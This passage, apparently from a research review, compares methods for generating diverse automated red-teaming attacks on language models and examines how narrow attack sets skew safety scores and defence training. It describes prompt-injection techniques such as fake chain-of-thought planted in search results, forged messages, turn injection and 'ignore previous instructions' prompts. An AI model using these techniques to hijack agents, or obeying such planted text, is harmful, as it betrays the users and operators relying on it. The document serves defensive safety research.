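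The study compared curated benchmarks with people, so it does not show that attacker models would miss the same classes. Automated attackers that face a live defence also seem to use disguise. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its search tried encoded text, several languages, fake system logs and false signs that the task was already complete, without being guided towards particular strategies. These are forms of obfuscation and structural spoofing, the two classes with the largest gaps. The attacker in *AutoPI*, which worked from the PIAtlas list, succeeded with all six classes against one target. The benchmarks' narrowness therefore probably comes more from their fixed templates than from who wrote them.

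### Context, language and expertise

Practitioners who defend human testing usually point to failures that take particular knowledge to recognise. The Korean graduates who drew out a chatbot's bias about universities and the Nigerian writers who asked about a regional exam board both relied on such knowledge. OpenAI adds that some of its human exercises explore areas where it has no clear policy yet. An attacker model rewarded according to a written rule gets no reward for a failure that breaks no existing rule, so its training doesn't encourage it to search those areas.

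Human testers can also miss failures if they lack the right background. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. After a total of 240 hours, the testers had recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for six automated attacks combined. People therefore recovered at least 11 answers that the automated attacks missed, but the researchers suspect that specialists would have done better.

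Language can limit a human exercise in the same way. The red-teamers in that study were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a contestant at the DEF CON hacker conference recalls that the organisers began requiring submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean. An attacker model can write in both languages, but its developer would face the same problem judging the replies.

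OpenAI expects that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Automated testing will need this expertise too, because people have to check the judge model. A chemist may be most useful for recognising that an apparently harmless answer is a failure, whether a person or a model wrote the prompt.

Only the biology experiment included an attempt by an attacker model, so the other accounts don't show that a model would have missed the same failures.

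### New attacks from models

Models have also found attacks that were new to the people running them. During training, GPT-Red developed a method that OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought. The attacker writes text that imitates the target's private reasoning and plants it in something the target reads, such as a search result. The target treats the planted reasoning as its own and acts on it. In one set of tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

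OpenAI describes the method as new when GPT-Red found it, but other researchers discovered it independently at around the same time, so it isn't a failure that only a model could find. GPT-Red's discovery does show that an attacker model can go beyond the techniques its developers already know. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* apparently did not, since the researchers who reviewed its attacks noticed no strategy missing from the existing literature or the internet.

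The two attackers differed in both their underlying models and their training, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. GPT-Red's early attacks were simple commands to ignore previous instructions, and more complex attacks appeared only later in training. A developer who judged an attacker model by its first few thousand prompts could conclude that it would not find anything new.

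## Which methods widen a generated set, and at what cost?

Developers have tried to widen generated sets by rewarding the attacker model for novelty, making it cover a list of categories, changing the target during training, and giving it outside material. These methods can reduce the number of successful attacks, take more computing time or make prompts less readable. A gain in diversity is more convincing if it also appears on a measure not used in training. It also matters whether a method can find failures outside the categories its designers listed.

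### Rewards for novelty

The most direct remedy for mode collapse is to reward the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained an attacker to maximise the average of

R(y) − β log [p(x) / p₀(x)] − λ₀ log p(x) + λ₁ B₁(x) + λ₂ B₂(x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the target's reply and R(y) is a classifier's toxicity score for the reply. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model p₀. The third rewards prompts that the attacker itself considers unlikely, which makes its writing more random. The last two terms compare the prompt with everything the attacker has written so far in training:

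B₁(x) = −(Self-BLEU of x against all earlier prompts)

B₂(x) = −(sum of cosine similarities between x and all earlier prompts)

A message that copies an earlier one therefore earns less, even if it gets the soup recipe.

The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. Against targets that follow instructions, the method drew more toxic replies than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and its prompts varied more in both wording and meaning. Of the simpler remedies, raising the temperature to 2.0 added less diversity, and a stronger drift penalty added diversity but made the attacks less successful.

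The reward Hong and colleagues used included both of their diversity measures, so some improvement on them was to be expected. It is more informative that diversity of meaning also rose when they added only the reward for new wording. But the gain may not extend to harm types, since the attacker that Yun and colleagues trained with a novelty bonus kept writing about weaknesses in computer networks.

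A novelty reward can also lead an attacker to prompts that exploit the classifier's mistakes. The method found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic from a safety-trained Llama 2 model. The four examples in the main text of the paper are all harmless questions, such as one about the most important thing a child can do for a parent. Llama 2 replied that a child cannot do anything for a parent, and the classifier gave that reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The reply is absurd, but most developers would not call it a safety failure.

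The novelty rewards also need careful weighting. If they are too strong, the attacker learns to produce novel prompts at the expense of successful ones, and the right weights may differ from one target to another. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that a diversity term helped on unfamiliar goals but sometimes made training collapse.

### Success as a threshold

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, made two changes to the curiosity method. First, the attacker no longer tries to make replies as toxic as possible. It maximises novelty while keeping the average toxicity score above a threshold d:

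maximise novelty − λ (d − average toxicity score), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ rises while the attacks' average effectiveness is below the threshold and falls when it is above. Once the attacks are effective enough on average, there is little to gain from making them more effective, so training can focus on variety. A second threshold, for fluency, keeps the prompts readable in the same way.

The second change is to compare each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours among the earlier prompts. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 messages to the restaurant's assistant and then finds one with a similarity of 0.1 to all of them. If it sends that message 16 times, the message's average similarity to the whole history rises only from 0.1 to about 0.101, so the attacker can keep repeating it with almost no penalty. But its average similarity to its 16 nearest neighbours rises from 0.1 to 1,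 so comparing it with only those neighbours penalises the repeats heavily.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the curiosity method until its success rates roughly matched their own method's, to make the comparison fair. In this table, higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity of wording (Self-BLEU) | Mean distance in meaning | Vendi Score for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
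| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

At a success rate of about 87%, DiveR-CT barely increased the mean distance, but it raised the Vendi Score by 45%. The Vendi Score was not part of the reward, although both use the same kind of similarity. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the number of successes by 44% and added little variety of meaning, increasing the mean distance only from 0.38 to 0.40.

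A further experiment shows why it matters which measure a study reports. When the researchers went back to comparing each prompt with the whole history, the mean distance, which was the quantity in the attacker's reward, rose from 0.39 to 0.41, but all three other diversity scores fell.

Zhao and colleagues also rescored the attacks with a classifier not used in training. Attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse under the new classifier, while DiveR-CT's held up better than those of either rival method. This check is useful, but judging by its name, the second classifier detects Danish hate speech, which makes it an odd choice for scoring English replies.

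Neither method needs a list of harm types, so in principle both can find failures that nobody had named, but in practice they are limited to harms the classifier can recognise. DiveR-CT found attacks related to cybersecurity only after the researchers switched to Llama Guard 2, which recognises more kinds of harm.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another way to avoid a single winning attack is to train the attacker to use each prompt in proportion to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, did this with a GFlowNet. As Yun and colleagues describe the method, training reduces

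loss(x) = [log p(x) + log Z − log W(x)]², where W(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Here r(x) is the prompt's average toxicity score and Z is a constant that the attacker learns. The loss is zero for every prompt only if p(x) = W(x)/Z. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has the same ideal distribution, so a small β makes a GFlowNet's ideal output just as narrow. The practical advantage of a GFlowNet is that it can learn from stored prompts as well as its latest ones, which helps it retain kinds of attack that it has stopped generating. It can still settle on the attacks that are easiest to find, as happened with the GFlowNet attacker that kept generating questions about where people live.

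### Filling a grid

Instead of hoping that variety in embeddings will produce variety in harm types, a developer can require every harm type directly. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid with ten harm types on one side and ten attack techniques on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for its combination. After filling the grid with rough first attempts, the program repeats these steps:

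1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells with weak attacks.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's harm type, then rewrites it again to fit the technique.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares the reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt.
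5. The prompt that drew the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

In the restaurant example, a role-play request for the soup recipe might become a misspelled request for another diner's phone number. Reusing old prompts helps because an attack that works for one harm often needs only small changes to work for another. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

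Step 3 turned out to be essential for variety. It discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts.

| | With the similarity check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the check, the program copied a few highly effective prompts into many cells. The grid was full with or without the check, so counting filled cells would not have exposed the repetition. The check compares a new prompt only with the prompt it came from, so the better compression ratio of the whole set is a real gain on another measure, although both measures count words. The check lowered the success rate by seven percentage points.

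The grid's labels are also uncertain, because each prompt is placed in the cell its rewrite targeted and no classifier checks whether it belongs there. The label checks in *AutoPI* showed that attacker models do not always use the intended technique. Samvelyan and colleagues did check harm types with Llama Guard, which counted an attack as successful only if the reply violated the assigned category. About 95% of the prompts passed for one Llama 2 model. They had no equivalent check for techniques.

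Rainbow Teaming also outperformed PAIR on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. Samvelyan and colleagues used the same model to write 1,000 prompts with Rainbow Teaming and 2,000 with PAIR. Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of the behaviours and PAIR elicited 11 according to Llama Guard, but the benchmark's own, stricter classifier counted only seven and one. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were also less repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 0.51 compared with 0.74 for PAIR's.

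Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs far more computing than simpler attacks and that one run produces only as many prompts as there are cells. A larger grid would hold more prompts, but the search cannot add a row for a harm that the grid's designers left out.

### Training attackers to fill the grid

Rainbow Teaming searches for individual prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT) instead trains attackers that can write new prompts for any cell on request. Its grid has 14 harm types and 11 techniques, or 154 cells. The reward for a prompt x, written for harm type c and technique s, is the average over the target's replies y of

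P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × toxicity(x, y)

The first two factors are judge models' probabilities that the attack has the requested harm type and technique. Suppose the attacker has to use role-play to obtain private information. A convincing role-play might have a technique probability of 0.8 and a toxicity score of 0.9. If it clearly concerns privacy, with a harm-type probability of 0.9, multiplying the three numbers gives a reward of about 0.65. If it asks for the soup recipe instead and the harm-type probability falls to 0.1, the reward is only about 0.07.

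QDRT trains four small attackers at once and gives each one some of the techniques. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the techniques according to what each attacker writes most often. It also stores earlier prompts separately for each cell, so successes in an easy cell cannot push out examples from a hard one.

The table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method filled for three targets.

| Source of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
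|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety datasets | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Same datasets, expanded with PAIR | 37% | 32% | 35% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned attacker, no cell specified | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned attacker, told which cell to fill | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Much of the gain came from telling the attacker which harm type and technique to use. A fine-tuned attacker given both, with no reinforcement learning, filled at least as many cells as the GFlowNet. Having several attackers mattered less for coverage, since QDRT with two attackers still filled 96% of the cells for Gemma.

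Rainbow Teaming's results here also give reason to doubt its own labels, because its prompts filled only 40% to 66% of the grid once judge models assigned the cells. The comparison with the trained attackers is somewhat unfair, though, because Rainbow Teaming started from the public datasets and the trained attackers from the expanded version.

In this study, a filled cell need not contain a successful attack, so the paper also reports the QD-Score, which adds up the toxicity scores of the best prompts in all the cells. Dividing this by the number of filled cells gives QDRT average scores of about 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 for the three targets, compared with 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for the GFlowNet. QDRT therefore fills more cells with little loss in the average strength of the attacks.

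QDRT's reward and its main test use the same grid, so its high coverage partly reflects training for the test. When a new judge model, Qwen3.6, relabeled the techniques, QDRT's QD-Score was still 25% to 34% higher than the GFlowNet's, compared with 22% to 29% originally. This makes it unlikely that the attackers had only learned how one judge labels prompts. The relabeling does not test how the attackers would do on a different list of techniques, and the new judge did not relabel the harm types or rescore toxicity.

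Training QDRT took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for the GFlowNet and ordinary reinforcement learning. It was faster because it trained attackers in parallel, and all three methods used the same number of evaluations. A developer with enough hardware would therefore save time, but not necessarily compute.

### Choosing goals before attacks

A developer can also specify what each attack should achieve without fixing a grid in advance. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first use automated methods to generate varied goals, then use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve them.

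Each goal consists of an instruction and a set of criteria. The instruction and an example attack make up the attacker's prompt, and the criteria determine the reward. For example, one goal in the paper is to get an AI to persuade its user to exercise every day. An attack that made the AI do something else, however harmful, would not meet that goal's criteria.

Rewarding each goal separately removes one of the main incentives for the attacker to collapse onto a single request. Suppose the restaurant's developer draws evenly from ten goals, one for each forbidden behaviour. If breaking any rule earned the same reward, the attacker could ask for the soup recipe every time, but with a separate reward for each goal, that request would earn nothing in nine cases out of ten.

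Giving an attacker different goals does not by itself make its techniques varied. The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained had many different harmful requests to pursue, but it presented nearly all of them as research for a novel. Beutel and colleagues aim for attacks that are both diverse and effective, which requires varying both the goals and how the attacker pursues each one.

Generated goals can go beyond a fixed list of categories, an advantage over Rainbow Teaming and QDRT. But they can still have gaps, like the model-written list of categories that Zhu and colleagues replaced. Each goal also needs sound criteria, because an attacker will learn to exploit a badly written rule just as it exploits a classifier's mistakes.

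### Changing the target

Active Attacks, a method by Yun and colleagues, fixes the weaknesses an attacker has found and then lets the attacker try again. In each round, the attacker trains against the target for a fixed number of steps, and the program saves its successful prompts. The target then writes refusals to those prompts and is fine-tuned on them. Before the next round, the program resets the attacker to its original state and clears its store of recent prompts so that it does not stay near its old attacks. After the last round, a new attacker is trained on the successful prompts from all rounds.

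In the restaurant example, the first attacker might get the recipe through role-play. Once the assistant has learned to refuse role-play, that attack stops working and the next attacker has to find a different one. Attackers therefore find the easy attacks first and harder ones later. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds.

Yun and colleagues report that Active Attacks found prompts in six of Llama Guard 2's 11 hazard categories, whereas each earlier method's published examples fall into a single category. The count of six is based on only six published examples. One of them just asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, which few people would call an attack, but Llama Guard 2 flagged the exchange as specialised advice. The plots for four target models are stronger evidence. They show a wider spread over categories when the researchers added Active Attacks to a GFlowNet, even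 though the reward had no term for categories.

The same classifier supplied both the reward and the categories, so its mistakes could affect both. In a test with a different classifier, the mean cosine distance was 0.53 with Active Attacks and 0.47 with the GFlowNet alone, a modest gain with some uncertainty in both numbers. The success rate was also higher, at 87% compared with 82%, but the paper reports the same 87.35% for an experiment with the original classifier, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

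Active Attacks adds roughly 6% to training time, since fine-tuning the target took 78 minutes on top of about 22.5 hours of attacker training. Replacing the attacker with a larger Llama model raised the success rate from 87% to 97% but made the prompts less varied, with the mean distance between them falling from 0.78 to 0.65.

*Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes a simpler version that does not change the target and instead withholds the reward for any prompt the attacker has already discovered. Its effect depends on what counts as the same prompt. If only exact copies lose their reward, the attacker can change one word and earn the reward again, whereas fine-tuning the target may make it refuse close paraphrases too.

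The same paper's other technique trains two attackers together and rewards them for differing from each other, as measured by the KL divergence between their outputs. This prevents both from settling on the same attack, but it does not guarantee variety within either one, since each attacker could repeat a single message and still differ completely from the other.

### Training against many defenders

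A developer can also use several targets at once. In preliminary runs for GPT-Red, OpenAI trained the attacker together with a single defending model, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Including many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, reduced this problem.

The likely reason is that models have different weaknesses. Suppose one message gets the recipe from each of nine assistants 60% of the time, while each assistant also has its own weakness that works 90% of the time. An attacker that sends the same message to all nine succeeds 60% of the time, but one that first finds out which assistant it faces can reach 90%. The attacker therefore earns more reward by using nine attacks instead of one. It has no incentive to find a second attack on any one assistant, so the number of different assistants limits how much variety this method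 can produce.

OpenAI tested the idea by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and trying the attacks that had worked on one against the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit particular models. But this test measures differences between defenders, and OpenAI gives no diversity score for the attacks on a single defender or for the runs that collapsed. OpenAI judges that GPT-Red writes varied attacks even for the same task, but it bases this judgement on reading the attacks.

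An attacker trained against a fixed defender was better against that defender but worse against others, and it was more likely to collapse. This agrees with Active Attacks, in which a changing target widened the search. However, Tava's attackers narrowed even though their target was also learning, so a single changing target is not always enough.

Rainbow Teaming also shows how much the choice of target matters. Prompts developed against a Llama 2 model succeeded 64% of the time against Mistral 7B, but prompts developed against Mistral 7B succeeded only 1% of the time against the Llama 2 model. An attacker that trains only against a weak model may never have to learn the attacks that work on a strong one.

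Active Attacks added little more than an hour to the training of a small attacker. GPT-Red's training run was far larger, but most of its computing power went toward a stronger attacker and more realistic tasks, not diversity alone.

### Adding outside material

All these methods depend partly on what people give them at the start. Rainbow Teaming uses handwritten examples for each of its ten techniques. Lee and colleagues (2025) started their GFlowNet attacker with 3,003 harmful prompts from two public datasets, one of them AdvBench. Zhao and colleagues object that such an attacker has little incentive to look for kinds of attack missing from its starting data.

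QDRT's experiments support the concern about starting data. The public datasets covered only 11% to 13% of its grid, and the researchers blamed the datasets' poor quality for the weak attacks in an early experiment. Expanding the prompts in these datasets with PAIR almost tripled coverage before any attacker was trained.

A developer can widen a set by recombining techniques that people have already used, as *WildTeaming at Scale* does. Its 5,688 clusters of tactics from real users allow more than 16 million pairs. Many of these pairs would make no sense, and none would contain a tactic missing from the original conversations, so the range of the source material still matters.

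Personas, like those in *PersonaTeaming*, can change a prompt's wording without changing its technique. A political strategist and a yoga instructor might make the same request in very different words, but both use role-play. A developer who uses personas should therefore count techniques and harm types as well as measure the distance between prompts.

Seed prompts and strategies written by people can also add subjects, as shown by the larger number of places in the Seed2Harvest prompts. For failures that depend on local knowledge, human input may matter more than the choice of training method. An attacker model with a novelty reward could eventually write about forged results from a West African examining board, but it would get no reward if its classifier didn't label the reply harmful. Someone who knows the exam system can supply both the prompt and the rule for judging the reply.

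## What does a narrow set do to safety scores and training?

If a set of red-teaming prompts lacks an attack technique that works, the safety score does not reflect the model's weakness to it, and training on the set may not remove that weakness. The effect on scores follows from simple arithmetic, but the effect on training is harder to establish because more varied attacks are often stronger too.

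### How an average hides a weak technique

Suppose the restaurant's developer tests the assistant with 500 requests for the soup recipe, most of them direct.

| Attack technique | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Role-play | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Translation exercise | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Forged message from the manager | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 500 | 17 | 3.4% |

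The overall success rate is 3.4%. It would be 17.5% if each technique had the same number of prompts. An attacker who discovers the forged message can send nothing else and get the recipe 60% of the time.

If the attacker model had never written a forged message, the estimated rate would be 2.2%, and the results would give no sign of the problem. Near-duplicates make an estimate look more precise than it is, but the error from omitting forged messages would remain even if every prompt were independent, and adding thousands of direct requests would not bring the estimate closer to 60%.

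A narrow set can also make a model look worse than it is. An attacker that wrote only forged messages would produce an attack success rate of 60%, even though the assistant resists nearly all other requests.

### Why the lowest score is still too high

A developer can avoid averaging by reporting the technique that the target resists least. *AutoPI* explains why this still flatters the target if the tests leave out some techniques. Let R be the target's survival rate against one class of techniques, meaning the share of scenarios in which it withstands the best attacker limited to that class. Then

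lowest R among tested classes ≥ lowest R among all classes

Adding a class of attack to the tests can lower the minimum survival rate but never raise it. The assistant's survival rates are 40% for forged messages and 99%, 96% and 95% for the other three classes, so the minimum is 95% if the tests leave out forged messages and 40% if they include them. The two sides of the formula are equal only if the tests include a class with the lowest survival rate of all.

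Even the true minimum is too optimistic if attackers can use more than one technique. Suppose the restaurant has ten branches with slightly different assistants. Forged messages break six of them, and role-play breaks only two, both among the other four. The survival rate is 40% against forged messages and 80% against role-play, but only 20% of the assistants withstand an attacker who tries both.

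The formula describes true survival rates, but small samples can push the measured minimum below the true one. If a target withstands 90% of attacks with each of ten techniques, and the developer sends 20 prompts per technique, there is a 76% chance that at least one technique will have a measured survival rate of 80% or less. So it makes sense to retest the technique that appears weakest with new prompts.

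*AutoPI* illustrates the problem with results from Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to *AutoPI*, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but withstood an attacker restricted to turn injection in only 36% of the same scenarios. Turn injection is a form of structural spoofing, which disguises where text comes from.

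The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios and the specialist broke 64%, so the specialist alone broke at least 24% of all scenarios. Between 0% and 36% survived both attackers. If the general attacker was free to use turn injection, it probably tried the technique too few times. A taxonomy score that counts a technique as covered after one success would miss this, because most of the technique's uses may still be untested.

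### Choosing the wrong defence

A narrow test can also change which defence looks best. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent. They tested the defences against five families of fixed templates and six adaptive attacks, which revise an injection after observing what the agent does. The table gives the average success rates for four of the defences.

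| Defence | Fixed templates | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PI-Guard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Prompt sandwiching puts trusted reminders around untrusted text, and Meta-SecAlign trains the model to ignore instructions in that text. MELON runs the agent a second time in secret to check whether the text is steering it.

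The PI-Guard filter cut the success rate of the fixed templates by 90%, but against adaptive attacks it did no better than having no defence. Prompt sandwiching looked like the worst of the four defences on the templates but came second against adaptive attacks, ahead of MELON and PI-Guard.

The two columns differ in more than the variety of attacks, because the adaptive attackers tuned their injections to each defence. The adaptive attacks also ran on only 40 scenarios, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, while the templates ran on 420. Comparisons within a column are therefore more reliable than comparisons across a row. The change in ranking is still a good reason not to choose a defence by its score on a few templates.

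These averages also hide the worst results. Defences that did well on the templates, including PI-Guard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, let through up to 50% of attempts with the adaptive attack that worked best against each. *AutoPI* notes a similar pattern in the *ASPIRE* results, where three defences each removed some vulnerabilities but none reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

### Training on two templates

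He and colleagues also tested the effect of training a model on a narrow set of attacks. They used RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, to write injections against the Qwen model. They rewrote the successful hijackings as examples of correct behaviour, added these to a training set of fixed-template attacks, and fine-tuned the model on the combined set. The generated attacks clustered on two templates, Important Messages and Tool Knowledge.

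After training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks, InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* cites this as evidence that training against a narrow attacker leaves the defender vulnerable to other attacks, though the full results are more mixed.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of InjecAgent attacks | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Average success of five template families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
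| Success of one adaptive attack, Genetic Search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

Training made the model safer on average and against the adaptive attack, but more vulnerable to InjecAgent and worse at its ordinary tasks. The average probably overstates how much training helps against unfamiliar attacks, because the five families include both templates on which the training attacks had clustered.

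The experiment can't show that the clustered attacks caused the rise in the success rate of InjecAgent attacks. The "before" figures match those of the model with no defence, and the experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned only on the fixed templates. The rise is also small, about 21 extra successes in 420 cases, and comes from a pilot with one small model.

Narrow training could plausibly cause harm, though. If every attack in a training set is presented as an important message, a model may learn to distrust that framing and follow instructions that lack it. *AutoPI* cites a related case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training to recognise injections in tool results made early versions of a model more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

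### Does wider training data help?

To widen the training attacks, He and colleagues built a method called RETA that rewards the attacker for new strategies. A language model summarises the strategy behind each injection, and an algorithm condenses the summaries into a dictionary of recurring ones. A judge model then gives each new injection a score E, from 1 if the dictionary explains little of its strategy to 5 if it explains all of it:

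diversity reward = 1 − (E − 1) / 4

In the restaurant example, a role-play request would earn 0 if the dictionary already fully explained role-play, while a forged message from the manager could earn 1. Every 50 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary to include successful strategies that scored 1 or 2, so the attacker cannot keep earning the full reward for the same strategy.

The researchers ran RL-Hammer with and without this reward. They trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it on ChatInject, a family of attacks they had kept out of that phase. Between the first and last phases, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it.

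The trends favour the diversity reward, but the final result with it, 20%, only equals the first result without it. The first two defenders also differed by 30 percentage points, although the attacks they trained on were about equally familiar by the study's own measure. This suggests results from single defenders vary a lot for reasons other than the familiarity of the attacks.

The source of the training attacks made a larger difference. Against a defender trained only on fixed templates, attacks from unseen template families succeeded 26.0% of the time and Genetic Search succeeded 50.0% of the time. Against a defender trained on RETA's generated attacks, the rates were 4.19% and 17.5%. The variety of the generated attacks may explain the gap, but so may their strength. Every generated attack in the training set had already hijacked the undefended model, while the templates used to start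 the process had succeeded only 6% to 17% of the time in a pilot.

A defender can also improve without more varied attacks. In the two-template experiment, He and colleagues trained another version of the model to reason about whether each action followed from the user's request. The average success rate of the five template families fell from 19.6% to 4.19%. A model that learns this general rule may not need to see every technique. But the paper reports the same 4.19% and the same rate of completed user tasks for the defender trained on RETA's attacks, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

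Holding the amount of data fixed gives a better test of coverage. *AutoPI* reports that a jailbreak study did this and found that robustness to unseen attacks improved as the training set covered more attack skills. It also cites the HarmBench researchers' finding that adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it) protected least against attacks unlike those in training.

AutoPI's attacks cover most of its taxonomy, but its creators have not trained a defender on them. They propose training some defenders on AutoPI's attacks and others on attacks from other attackers, with equal training budgets, then testing each defender on adaptive attacks kept out of training. To isolate the effect of variety, the training attacks would also need to be equally strong.

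### When one kind of example covers another

How much variety helps may depend on what a model has to learn. Checkervarty (2026) studied this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One type of probe detected high-stakes situations, another detected replies that could injure a person, and a third checked whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

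Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on sets of 10 to 590 of them, with eight random samples at each size, and tested the probes on 6,462 other conversations from 14 sources. The score was the probability that a probe would rank a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For n training samples, the fitted curve is

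score = L + (U − L) / [1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ]

L is the starting score, U is the score the curve approaches, and k controls the curve's steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of samples that gives half the improvement from L to U. Its median was 22 for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes but 164 for the instruction probes. If k is 1, 80 samples give 78% of that improvement when m is 22, but only 33% when m is 164.

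Instruction probes might need more data because each kind of conversation is harder to learn, or because examples of one kind don't help with another. To find out which, Checkervarty labelled every training conversation by the test source it was written to resemble. For the instruction probes, each source represented a different failure, such as refusing without justification or contradicting a supplied document. Checkervarty then trained the probes on one kind of conversation, on all kinds, or on all except the kind in the test.

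| | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Half-gain size, using only the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixed samples that equal one of the tested kind | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Share of improvement kept without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | about 67% |
| Score on other kinds after training on one | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Each kind took about the same number of examples to learn, so difficulty explains little of the gap. The main difference was how well examples of one kind could substitute for examples of another. For high-stakes situations, examples of almost any kind worked. For instructions, one example of the right kind helped as much as about five from the mixture, close to the six expected if the other kinds gave no help. The order was the same for real conversations.

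More data did not make up for a vague prompt to the generator. When the prompt described only the concept and not the kinds of conversation in the test, instruction probes averaged 0.71 with 590 samples. Probes trained on real conversations from the test sources reached 0.98. Changing the generator had little effect on how many samples a probe needed.

These were kinds of conversation rather than attack techniques, and nobody was trying to fool the probes, so the numbers may not apply to red teaming. The restaurant's developer could still use the transfer test, by training a detector on role-play requests and testing it on translation exercises. If the detector works almost as well on the translation exercises, adding them to the training set would gain little. The developer would still need them in the test set to check that the detector continues to work on them.

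### GPT-5.6 on attacks kept out of training

Training on generated attacks can also prepare a model for human attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model resisted every human attack replayed from the competition of Dziemian and colleagues.

It did less well on other material that OpenAI had kept out of training. This material included GPT-Red attacks, one dataset from each broad area such as web search, and all of agentic coding, where a model works on software with tools. The share of attacks resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

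This gap does not mean that human attacks are easier to resist than generated ones. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half, while the human attacks were old ones replayed unchanged. OpenAI also warns that labeling and grading errors sometimes make a score of 100% impossible.

The result on human attacks shows that a model trained partly on generated attacks can resist attacks by other authors in unfamiliar scenarios. It is unclear how much of that resistance came from the variety of GPT-Red's attacks, because they were also strong and numerous, GPT-5.6 had other safety training, and OpenAI did not train a second version on a narrow selection of the same attacks.

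In a smaller experiment that comes closer to a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained defenders against a fixed attacker model, a fixed attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that kept learning alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender. That attacker probably found new strategies as the defender learned to block old ones, but it also became stronger, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety either.
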